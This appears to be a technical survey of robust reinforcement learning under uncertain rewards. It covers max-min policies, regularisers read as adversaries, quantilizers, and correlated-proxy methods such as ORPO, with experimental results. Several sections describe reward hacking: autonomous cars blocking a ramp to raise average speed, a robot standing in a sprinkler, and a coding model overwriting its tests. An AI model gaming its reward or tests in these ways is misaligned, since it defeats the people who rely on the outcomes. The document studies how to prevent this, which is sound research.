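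The linear program can give a policy that looks odd in a single state, because a risk in one state can hedge a risk in another. The best behaviour in a state can therefore depend on how likely the agent is to start elsewhere. In an example from Grand-Clément, an unknown number t lies between 0 and 1. The best action in state X is worth 1 − t. In state Y, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one is worth 2t − 1. An agent that always starts in Y should take the safe action, since the risky one could be worth −1. But if the agent is equally likely to start in X or Y, and only its first action counts, the risky action helps because it is worth most when X is worth least. Taking it half the time guarantees an average of 0.25, whereas always taking the safe action in Y guarantees only 0.

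### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose there is one state with two actions, and their rewards are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A policy that takes the first action with probability x scores x under one reward and 1 − x under the other, so its worst-case value is

min(x, 1 − x).

Always taking the same action guarantees no reward, while tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Every deterministic policy here has the lowest possible worst-case value, whereas in ordinary training some deterministic policy is always optimal.

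An optimal policy can still use little randomness. A linear program has a solution at a corner of its feasible region, where few of the unknowns are above zero. With K candidate rewards, some optimal policy therefore uses one action per state plus at most K − 1 extra actions in total. With two candidates, that policy randomises in at most one state, however large the environment is.

The order of play matters in the coin example. If the adversary had to choose between the two rewards first, the policy could respond with the right action and score 1. The minimax theorem guarantees that the order makes no difference when the score is linear in each side's choice and both sides choose from convex, closed and bounded sets. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The set of achievable occupancy measures meets these conditions, but a list of two rewards is not convex.

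Adding all mixtures of the two rewards fixes this without changing any policy's worst-case value, because each policy's score is linear in the reward and so is lowest at one of the two original rewards. The adversary can now choose (0.5, 0.5), under which every policy scores 0.5. Both orders of play then give 0.5.

The theorem also shows that a max-min policy is optimal for one particular reward, the worst one. But training on that reward in the usual way may not produce a max-min policy. In this example, every policy is optimal under the worst reward, (0.5, 0.5), so training on it could produce a policy with a worst-case value of 0.

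All this assumes the policy cannot observe its rewards in deployment. If it could, it would take one random action, learn which of the two rewards applied and act correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, that would raise the normalised guarantee from 0.5 to 0.95. Grand-Clément shows that observing rewards gives no advantage when the set is convex. For example, if people's real preferences might be an even mixture, nothing the policy could learn would raise its worst-case score.

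### Finding the mixture by repeated training

When the environment is too large for a linear program, a designer can get close to the solution by training many policies one after another. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, did this for an apprentice that watches an expert without knowing the expert's reward. They use the set with unknown weights on known features, and in their game the apprentice chooses a policy and the adversary chooses the non-negative weights.

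Without an expert, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Train a policy on the weighted reward by any ordinary method.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by exp(−η × the policy's score on that feature), where η sets the size of the change, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 for many rounds, then return a random mixture of all the policies.

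The update shifts weight towards features on which the latest policy scored low. In the coin example, each action scores 1 on one feature and 0 on the other. Suppose the first round's policy takes the first action. With η = 0.1, the weight on that action's feature falls from 0.5 to 0.475, so the second round's policy takes the other action, which restores equal weights. The policies keep alternating. Their mixture guarantees 0.5, but each policy alone has a worst-case value of 0, so keeping only the last one would lose the guarantee.

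If feature scores lie between 0 and 1 and η is well chosen, the mixture's worst-case value after T rounds is within √(ln K / (2T)) of the best possible, where K is now the number of features. For 1,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.034 with 10 features and only 0.048 with 100. The main drawback is that every round needs a full training run.

When an expert is available, the algorithm first subtracts the expert's score on each feature from the policy's score. Copying the expert would give a margin of 0 on every feature, so the best guaranteed margin is at least 0, and it can be higher. Suppose a human driver scores 0.5 on both speed and comfort, and some policy scores 0.6 and 0.7. That policy beats the driver by at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire's method can therefore produce a policy substantially better than the expert's, although they demonstrated this only on a toy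 video game. The result depends on knowing which direction is good for each feature, because a high score could count against the policy if a weight were negative.

### The penalty that a ball of rewards implies

A ball around the training reward contains too many rewards to list, but its worst member has a simple formula. Let δ(s, a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers each reward. The policy then loses Σ δ(s, a) λ(s, a). Suppose the squares of the errors can add up to at most d², which is an ℓ2 ball of radius d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss is at most d times the square root of Σ λ(s, a)², the ℓ2 norm of λ. The adversary reaches that limit by making each error proportional to the time spent there. The worst-case value is therefore

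J(π) − d √(Σ λ(s, a)²).

The norm is 1 for a policy that spends all its time on one state-action pair and 1/√N for one that divides its time equally among N pairs. Maximising the worst case therefore favours policies that spread their visits over more pairs.

Other balls give different penalties. If each error is at most d in absolute value, the penalty is exactly d for every policy, as explained earlier, so it does not change their ranking. If the absolute errors can add up to at most d, the adversary puts all of the error on the most visited pair, so the penalty is d times the largest entry of λ.

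For example, suppose two actions have training rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and d = 0.5. The last two columns give worst-case values.

| Quantity limited to 0.5 | Amount subtracted | Better action alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.5 × ℓ2 norm of λ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 0.5 × largest entry of λ | 0.50 | 0.70 |

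Under the ℓ2 ball, the best policy takes the better action with probability 4/7. The adversary then lowers the two rewards by 0.4 and 0.3, so both actions are worth 0.6. This policy scores 0.957 under the training reward, so robustness lowers the training score by 0.043 and raises the guaranteed score from 0.50 to 0.60. If d were smaller than the difference between the two training rewards, 0.1, the best policy would always take the better action.

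A suitable radius depends on the size of the environment. To allow an error of ε on all N pairs at once, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of ε√N. With 10,000 pairs, that radius also lets the adversary put an error of 100ε on a single pair. A designer who expects small errors everywhere would then be guarding mainly against one large error, so it may be better to also cap the error on each pair.

### Coupled errors in larger environments

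In *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) derive these penalties for a family of norms. When a single radius bounds the error in the entire reward function, a large error in one state reduces the error allowed in the others. If each state has its own radius instead, the penalty only encourages the policy to vary its actions within each state.

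Coupling rules out the usual planning shortcut of computing each state's value from the values of the states that follow. Adapting this method by using the worst reward at each step would let the adversary choose a different reward function in every state. Gadot and colleagues prove that this calculation solves the problem for a larger set of reward functions, the smallest one that contains the original set and has no links between states. The delivery robot described earlier would again be overcautious in choosing the road.

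Their own method improves the policy in small steps. Each step estimates the current policy's occupancy measure λ, lowers the rewards, and slightly improves the policy under the lowered rewards. For an ℓ2 ball, each reward falls by d λ(s, a)/‖λ‖₂, where ‖λ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of λ. The rewards must be lowered afresh at each step because the worst-case reward changes with the policy. Evaluating a policy takes about as much computation as it does without robustness. Gadot and colleagues prove that the gap to the best worst-case value shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The proof covers only norms between the two extremes, because the penalty for a limit on the sum of absolute errors has sharp corners.

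The radius is the same for every state-action pair, so the penalty can push a policy towards pairs whose rewards nobody has checked, just because the policy rarely visits them. Weighted norms avoid this. The designer gives each pair a weight w, which is large where the reward is trustworthy, and the ℓ2 penalty becomes d √(Σ λ²/w). Time spent on a pair with a weight of 0.01 then counts ten times as much inside the norm as time spent on a pair with a weight of 1.

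Gadot and colleagues first tested the method on small random environments. They drew 1,000 test rewards from a distribution with correlated errors, hidden from the agent, and measured the average over the worst 5%. The coupled ball gave better results than separate balls for each state and was less sensitive to a badly chosen radius.

They then trained neural networks on two control tasks, driving a car up a hill and moving a simulated four-legged robot. The training reward penalised the agent for being inside a certain zone, and they changed the extent of the zone in testing. When the zone differed a lot from the one used in training, their method beat both PPO, a standard training algorithm, and a version trained on several variations of the reward. It also beat PPO when the reward had not changed, so some of the advantage may come from their method's penalty making learning easier. Gadot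 and colleagues say earlier work had also observed this effect.

### KL and entropy penalties as adversaries

To keep training stable or encourage exploration, developers usually add a KL penalty (β times the divergence from a reference policy π₀) or a bonus for random actions. Each of these terms also corresponds to an adversary.

Consider a single state. The adversary can lower each reward r(a) by δ(a), where a negative δ(a) raises it, provided that

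Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

Define a new set of action probabilities q(a) = π₀(a) exp(δ(a)/β)/Z. Solving for δ(a) gives

δ(a) = β log(q(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z.

Averaging over the actions of the policy π then gives its loss:

Σ π(a) δ(a) = β KL(π‖π₀) − β KL(π‖q) + β log Z.

KL divergence is never negative and Z is at most 1, so neither of the last two terms can add to the loss. The adversary can therefore lower the score by at most β KL(π‖π₀). It reaches this maximum by setting δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which makes q equal to π and Z equal to 1. The policy's worst-case value is therefore the score minus the KL penalty. With many states, the same condition applies in each state, and the penalty is the average divergence over the states that the policy visits.

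*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this result in a more general way that also covers other measures of divergence. It shows that, under the worst reward, every action the best policy uses is equally good. For example, with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.73. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, making both 1.62. Raising the second reward adds little to the policy's expected reward, since the policy takes that action only 27% of the time, and it allows the adversary to cut the first reward further.

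Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a broader version in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. Maximising any concave function of the occupancy measure is equivalent to facing an adversary who can choose any reward but is penalised for moving away from the original. For a KL penalty with an even reference policy, the adversary's penalty in a single state is β(Z − 1). With β = 1, lowering every reward by 1 reduces the policy's expected reward by 1 but gives the adversary a penalty of 1.72, and lowering every reward by 5 gives a penalty of 147. Husain and colleagues also show that the worst reward typically consists only of potential-based shaping, so all policies perform equally well under it. As in the coin example, training on that reward alone would not recover the robust policy.

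The entropy of the action choices, −Σ π(a) log π(a), equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy. An entropy bonus therefore produces the same best policy as a penalty on that divergence, but the two give different guarantees.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that expected reward plus an entropy bonus equals a worst-case value over a set of rewards. With a bonus weight of 1, the worst reward in that set is r(a) − log π(a), which is never lower than the original because log π(a) is never positive. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the worst reward is 2.31 for both actions, and the set does not contain the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues object that this protects a policy only against increases in reward, and recommend using the KL form to interpret the result. *State Entropy Regularization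 for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by defining its set to exclude any reward that is higher than the original everywhere.

In Eysenbach and Levine's tests on four simulated control tasks, entropy-regularised and standard training both achieved high ordinary rewards, but only entropy-regularised training did well under the worst-case reward r − log π. This confirms the theory but is weak evidence of practical robustness, because entropy-regularised training maximises the average of that worst-case reward. Errors in a real reward may be quite different from this worst case.

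### When the implied set is not the one the designer wanted

The KL condition makes a strong assumption about the reference policy. Because the exponential is convex, Z can be at most 1 only if the average of δ(a) under π₀ is at most zero. The adversary therefore cannot lower the reference policy's expected reward in any state. If people dislike what the reference policy already does and the training reward does not reflect this, the true reward is outside the set.

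The condition also limits how much the adversary can lower the reward for one action, to β log(1/π₀(a)). With β = 1, the limit is 0.01 for an action that the reference policy takes 99% of the time, 0.69 for one it takes half the time and 13.8 for one it takes once in a million. The penalty therefore guards mostly against errors on rare actions, and the limit grows slowly as actions get rarer. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, the adversary could lower the rewards of the once-in-a-trillion answers, as a group, by only 27.6, but their errors exceeded 10,000. The true reward was far outside the set, so the penalty did not guard against these errors.

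A grid world from Brekelmans and colleagues shows another mismatch. The agent receives 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The entropy-regularised policy therefore protects against the possibility that water is better than the designer thought. A designer is more likely to worry that water is worse, and in that case the extra randomness does harm. Calculating β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) for a trained policy takes little compute and lets a designer check whether the errors the policy guards against are plausible.

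The implied set can also change with the policy. This happens in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem because the limit on the adversary applies to an average over the states that the policy visits. The theorem's problem therefore differs slightly from the max-min problem in the opening section, where every policy faces the same fixed set. Imposing the same limit in each state gives a smaller set that does not depend on the policy, and the guarantee still holds for that set.

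Even a single penalty can correspond to more than one set of rewards. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) connects the KL penalty to a set in which no reward can fall below its worst-case level for the current policy. In the example with two actions, both rewards must be at least 1.62, which excludes the training reward of 1 for the second action. Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a larger set with a different shape, which includes the training reward. Both sets give this policy the same worst-case value.

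Sometimes the implied set makes a standard method look unsuitable. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems that build candidate objects step by step for scientific discovery and score them with a proxy. It finds that generative flow networks, one method for this task, imply an inadequate set, and that another form of regularisation implies a more meaningful one.

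It is safer to choose the set of possible errors first and then derive the penalty from it. Derman and colleagues show how to do this when each state has its own set. The penalty in each state is then the largest loss that those errors could cause the policy, and planning converges as fast as it does for an ordinary problem. Liu and colleagues also start from an explicit limit on how far the reward may depart from the training reward.

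In principle, entropy-regularised training can solve the max-min problem for any set of rewards. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this by using log π*(a | s) as the reward, where π* is a max-min policy. But the designer must already know π* to write down that reward, so they would first have to solve the max-min problem another way.

Some useful sets of rewards still lack a ready-made penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers one such set, the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. The correlation links errors across states, so results that assume a separate set for each state do not apply.

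## Using a reference policy to limit the damage

Designers often have a policy they already trust, such as a model of how people drive or a language model before reinforcement learning. They may know roughly how much harm this reference policy does, or how closely the training reward follows the true reward on the policy's behaviour. Either kind of knowledge defines an uncertainty set and supports guarantees that are stronger when the trained policy stays closer to the reference policy.

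### Sampling from the best reference behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible behaviours by training utility, keeps the top fraction q and samples one of those at random. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. With q = 0.1 and human traders as the reference, a quantilizer would pick a random plan from the best 10% of the plans the traders would produce.

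Let Q(x) be the probability of behaviour x under the reference policy and P(x) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining behaviour by at most 1/q, so P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q. Now suppose each behaviour has a hidden cost c(x), which is never negative and which the training utility leaves out. Then

Σ P(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(x) c(x).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's, even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

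No other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected training utility than the quantilizer. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost also holds for a cost that falls on a single behaviour, so no behaviour can have a probability above Q(x)/q. A policy maximises expected training utility under that cap by giving the behaviour with the highest utility as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how the quantilizer assigns them.

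Quantilization also solves a max-min problem. Suppose the designer believes the reference policy's expected hidden cost is at most C, and the uncertainty set contains every utility function equal to the training utility minus a cost that fits this belief. The adversary puts the whole cost on the behaviour whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the reference policy. A quantilizer's worst-case value is then its expected training utility minus C/q, and for some q, no policy has a higher worst-case value.

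For example, let the reference policy's training utility be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let C be 0.005.

| Fraction q | Expected training utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1. Narrowing to the top 1% adds only 0.045 to the training utility but 0.45 to the possible cost, which leaves the designer no better off than with the reference policy.

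The cap also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed errors, where a policy produced one-in-a-trillion answers one time in a thousand with almost no KL penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would produce those answers at most one time in 100 billion. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. Its expected hidden cost is at most n times the reference policy's, because the hidden cost of the answer it keeps is no more than the total for all n draws.

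These bounds apply to whole plans. If an agent instead samples from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy, which makes the bound on hidden cost useless.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

A quantilizer does not use evidence that the training reward is a good proxy. *Correlated Proxies* argues that designers usually imagine some typical behaviour and write a reward that captures their aims for that behaviour. The paper therefore judges a proxy by its correlation with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour.

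Let λ₀ be the reference policy's occupancy measure. Shift and rescale the proxy reward and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under λ₀, and call the results R̃ and R. In this section, r stands for their correlation:

r = Σ λ₀(s, a) R̃(s, a) R(s, a).

A reward is an r-correlated proxy if r is above zero. This excludes the negative of the true reward, which would not be a reasonable proxy. Optimising a policy for such a proxy counts as reward hacking only if the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

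In the paper's version of the traffic example, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic where a ramp joins a motorway. When these cars drive as people do, average speed, the proxy, correlates with the true reward because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone makes the autonomous cars block the ramp. This raises the average speed because traffic on the motorway moves freely, but the cars on the ramp never reach their destinations.

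Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the proxy's huge error there barely affects the correlation. Bounding the error by ε at every state-action pair would have ruled this proxy out.

### Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation

If the proxy is reliable only on familiar behaviour, training should penalise unfamiliar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* measures unfamiliarity by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the trained policy's occupancy measure λ and the reference policy's:

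χ² = Σ λ(s, a)²/λ₀(s, a) − 1.

The χ² divergence is 0 when λ and λ₀ are equal. Adding 1 to it gives the average of λ/λ₀ over the trained policy's visits, so a χ² of 5 means that the pairs the trained policy visits are, on average, six times as common under that policy as under the reference policy.

Let E be the trained policy's average standardised proxy reward, Σ λ(s, a) R̃(s, a). The reference policy's average is 0, so E is the proxy improvement in standard deviations. *Correlated Proxies* proves that the improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

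(1/r) × (E − √(1 − r²) √χ²).

Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises this bound. In the proxy's original units, it maximises the proxy return minus σ√(1 − r²)√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The factor 1/r drops out because it is the same for every policy. The paper shows that the bound can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, so for a given χ², the largest gain it can guarantee is smaller for worse proxies, despite the factor 1/r. The multiplier of √χ² is 0.33 when r = 0.6 and 0.05 when r = 0.1.

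The usual KL penalty instead limits changes in the probabilities of actions. In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to very different outcomes. In the paper's example, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy includes the cost of treatment. Giving slightly less insulin each time keeps the policy's actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities, including KL, can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

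Using χ² rather than KL divergence also matters. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is only about 0.02, but the χ² divergence is about a million, so ORPO would subtract 1,000√(1 − r²) standard deviations for a proxy gain of less than 20.

The ratio λ/λ₀ is hard to calculate in large environments. ORPO estimates it by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart. The researchers tested the method on the traffic and insulin tasks and three others:

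- Pandemic: the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- Language model: a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one provides the true reward.
- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a grid world, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The ORPO column uses the χ² divergence between state-action occupancies. For the language model, each answer is a single action, so this is the same as a χ² penalty on actions.

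| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

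In all five tasks, training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and ORPO beat the reference policy. ORPO achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. However, each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who does not know the true reward could not have picked.

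### Maximising against every correlated reward

ORPO maximises a lower bound, but there may be no correlated reward that reaches it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead finds the exact worst case over every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r. These rewards all have the same average and standard deviation under the reference policy. With the average set to 0, a policy's worst-case value is also its guaranteed improvement over the reference policy.

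The difficulty is that the return is an average over the trained policy's visits, while the correlation is an average over the reference policy's. A change of measure puts both on the same footing. With L = λ/λ₀,

Σ λ R = Σ λ₀ L R.

The paper then finds the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting R and L into parts gives the same answer more directly. Any reward in the set can be written as

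R = r R̃ + √(1 − r²) W,

where W has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the proxy under λ₀. The ratio splits in the same way:

L = 1 + E R̃ + D.

The term E R̃ is the part of the change in behaviour that follows the proxy score, and D is the rest. The variance of L is χ², so the variance of D is χ² − E². Multiplying R by L and averaging over λ₀ gives rE + √(1 − r²) Σ λ₀ D W.

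The adversary controls only W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its best choice is W = −D/√(χ² − E²), so the worst-case reward is

R* = r R̃ − √(1 − r²) D/√(χ² − E²).

This reward is low wherever the policy goes more often than the proxy score accounts for. Under it, the policy's improvement over the reference policy is

**r E − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E²),**

and under any other reward in the set the improvement is at least as large.

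If r = 0.6, then √(1 − r²) = 0.8, and a policy with E = 2 and χ² = 5 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √1 = 0.4 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy improvement to E = 3 but also raises χ² to 34, the guarantee falls to 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × √25 = −2.2, so the policy may now be much worse than the reference policy. At E = 3, the guarantee is positive only if χ² is below about 14.

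ORPO's bound gives 0.35 and −2.8 for the same two policies. The two bounds always have the same sign, because each is positive exactly when E exceeds √(1 − r²)√χ², but they can rank policies differently. Suppose the reference policy gets a proxy reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a new policy always gets +1. Then E and χ² are both 1, so all of the change follows the proxy and the max-min guarantee is 0.6. ORPO's objective is 0.20 for this policy and 0.21 for the policy with E = 2 and χ² = 5, so ORPO would prefer the second policy even though its guarantee is lower.

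A positive guarantee is hard to get. Suppose a policy makes a single decision and proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Sampling from the top 10%, as a quantilizer would, gives E = 1.75 and χ² = 9, and the guarantee is positive only if r exceeds 0.81. If W were unrelated to the change in policy, the policy would gain 1.05 standard deviations even at r = 0.6. Whether the max-min rule is too cautious here depends on how likely optimisation is to exploit the proxy's errors, as it did in the traffic example.

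### Unvisited behaviour and the unknown correlation

None of these guarantees covers a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The average, standard deviation and correlation that define the set all weight each pair by λ₀, so a pair with λ₀ = 0 doesn't affect them, and the adversary can make that pair's reward arbitrarily low without leaving the set. The formula for χ² divides by zero at such a pair, so a policy with any chance of visiting it has no guarantee.

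For rare pairs, the possible error is finite but large. If the reference policy spends a share p of its time at a pair, the adversary can lower the reward there to roughly −1/√p. For a pair that takes up one millionth of the policy's time, that is about −1,000, whereas the KL penalty with β = 1 guarded against a reduction of only 13.8. This strictness is useful against a coding model that starts to overwrite its tests, but it would equally discourage a better method that the reference policy almost never tries.

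There may also be no policy with a positive bound, even when some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards. *Correlated Proxies* constructs such a problem for every r between 0 and 1. It also constructs problems where maximising the bound gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

Finally, the designer has to guess r. For the policy with E = 2 and χ² = 5, if the true correlation were 0.3, the guaranteed improvement would fall from 0.4 to −0.35. As long as the policy has raised the proxy, the guarantee still holds if the true correlation is higher than the assumed one, so it is safer to guess low. People could score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour to estimate r, but any bias they share would affect the estimate.

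The max-min researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. A designer could use this method in practice, unlike ORPO's selection by true reward. But the search doesn't use the true reward, so it can't determine how well the proxy correlates with that reward.

### Results in the same five tasks

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that ORPO's original code barely trained the discriminator. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, about what guessing would give. The researchers trained it for longer, which lowered the loss to below 0.2 but raised the total training time from about 5 hours to 10 in the traffic task and from 7 to 37 in the insulin task. They also used the longer discriminator training with ORPO and called this version ORPO*.

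The reference policy would score 0 in every column of the table. The worst-case values use the r shown for each task and exclude behaviour that was new to the reference policy according to the discriminator or the samples.

| Task | r | True reward: ORPO | True reward: ORPO* | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO* | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.91 | 10.26 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
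| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.04 | 1.18 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.30 | – | 5.38 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.28 | 4.00 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than the original ORPO in every task. Longer discriminator training explains only part of this, since ORPO* was still far behind in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the language model task, averaging five reward models also gave a lower worst-case return than max-min training.

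On the true reward, however, the original ORPO did best in three of the five tasks (traffic, tomatoes and the language model). In the pandemic task it scored below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking, although it had improved on the reference policy in the earlier paper's experiments.

ORPO* also had the better worst case in the tomato task. The researchers note that the worst-case values omit behaviour that was new to the reference policy, and that max-min training spent less time on such behaviour (0.001% compared with 0.003%). But including it would reverse the result only if its reward were below about −13,500 standard deviations.

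All the worst-case values in the table are negative, so a designer who cared only about this measure would have done better to keep the reference policy. An exact solution to the max-min problem could not score below 0, because the reference policy, which scores 0, is always available. Training therefore failed to find the best worst-case policy, or the estimates of λ/λ₀ were wrong. The paper's convergence proof does not rule this out, because it shows only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help, up to errors in sampling and in the ratio.

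Tests with other correlations gave similar results. In the traffic task, when tested against the worst reward with a correlation of 0.9, the policy trained at r = 0.3 scored −22 and the one trained at r = 0.9 scored −9,330, even though the second was trained for that correlation. The tomato task showed the same pattern. Training with a low r seems to give more robust policies in practice, perhaps because the stronger penalty keeps them closer to behaviour the discriminator can evaluate.

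The discriminator may also miss new behaviour. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, it detected none under any policy. The researchers suggest that the network was undertrained or unable to recognise rare events.

### When the features of the reward are known

The set of all correlated rewards includes many that no person would hold. A second version of the method allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The adversary chooses the weights, which must be non-negative. The conditions on the average, the standard deviation and the correlation stay the same.

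This problem has no general closed-form solution. The researchers first transform the features to be uncorrelated and equally scaled, so they can solve for each weight separately. This changes the set somewhat, because non-negative weights on the transformed features can correspond to negative weights on the original ones. The reference policy also has to produce behaviour varied enough to distinguish the features.

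The researchers tested this version on the traffic and pandemic tasks. They calculated the worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's features, then over weighted sums of the true reward's features, some of which training had never used. The second test replaced speed with commute time in the traffic task and added political cost in the pandemic task.

| Task and features | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Max-min with known features |
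|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.44 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, true reward's features | −0.83 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.36 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic, true reward's features | −2.65 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

In both tasks, this version was the only method whose worst case beat the reference policy when the test used the proxy's features. It also gave up less true reward, scoring 16.46 in traffic, close to ORPO's 16.91, and 3.65 in the pandemic task, the highest of any method. But when the test included features missing from training, its worst case fell below zero in both tasks. In traffic it did worse than general max-min training, whose results did not change. In the pandemic task it was still the best of the four methods.

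The worst-case weights can also help a designer find a gap in the proxy. In the pandemic test with the true reward's features, the adversary gave the political cost a weight of 0.95 against ORPO's policy and 0 against the general max-min policy, which incurred no political cost. A designer can run that check only on features they have thought to measure. The researchers left the insulin simulator out of these tests because choosing among its many measures of the patient's health would have required clinical knowledge.

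## Solving the problem when the utility is a general function of behaviour

The linear programs and penalties described so far mostly assume that each possible utility is an expected reward. Other goals, such as visiting all states equally often, need different methods even when the utility is known, and the guarantees weaken when it is uncertain.

### Training on a known general utility

Ordinary planning methods give each state a value, which is the reward a policy can expect from that state onward. A general utility has no such values, because how much a visit adds to the utility depends on what else the policy does. In the three-state example from the opening section, visiting the bad state adds a lot of coverage if the policy usually visits the good state, and much less if it already visits both equally.

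Hazan and colleagues dealt with this by solving a series of ordinary problems:

1. Estimate how the current policy divides its time between states.
2. Calculate the derivative of the utility with respect to each state's share, and use these derivatives as rewards.
3. Train a new policy on those rewards by any ordinary method.
4. Add it to a mixture of all the policies so far, with a small weight, and repeat.

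For entropy, the derivative for state s is −log λ(s) − 1, so rarely visited states have high rewards. Suppose the current mixture heads for the good state 90% of the time. Its shares are then 0.426 for the good state and 0.047 for the bad one. Without the −1, which is the same for every state, the rewards are 0.85 and 3.05. The next policy therefore always heads for the bad state, and adding it to the mixture with a small weight makes the shares more even. If the method kept only the newest policy, it would jump between always heading for the good state and always heading for the bad one.

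If the utility is smooth, the bound on the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. For a utility whose derivatives are at most 1 and change no faster than the shares do, 461 rounds are enough to come within 0.1 of the best score. Entropy has to be smoothed first because its derivative is unbounded as a share approaches zero, and the bound for smoothed entropy grows with the number of states.

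Under the mixture, the agent picks one policy at the start and follows it throughout. Averaging the policies' action probabilities would give a different result. Suppose one policy turns left at two junctions and another turns right at both. An even mixture reaches the left-left exit half the time, but the averaged policy, which turns left or right with equal probability at each junction, reaches it only a quarter of the time. A utility can therefore be concave in the occupancy measure, so that a mixture's utility is at least the average of its policies' utilities, without being concave in the action probabilities.

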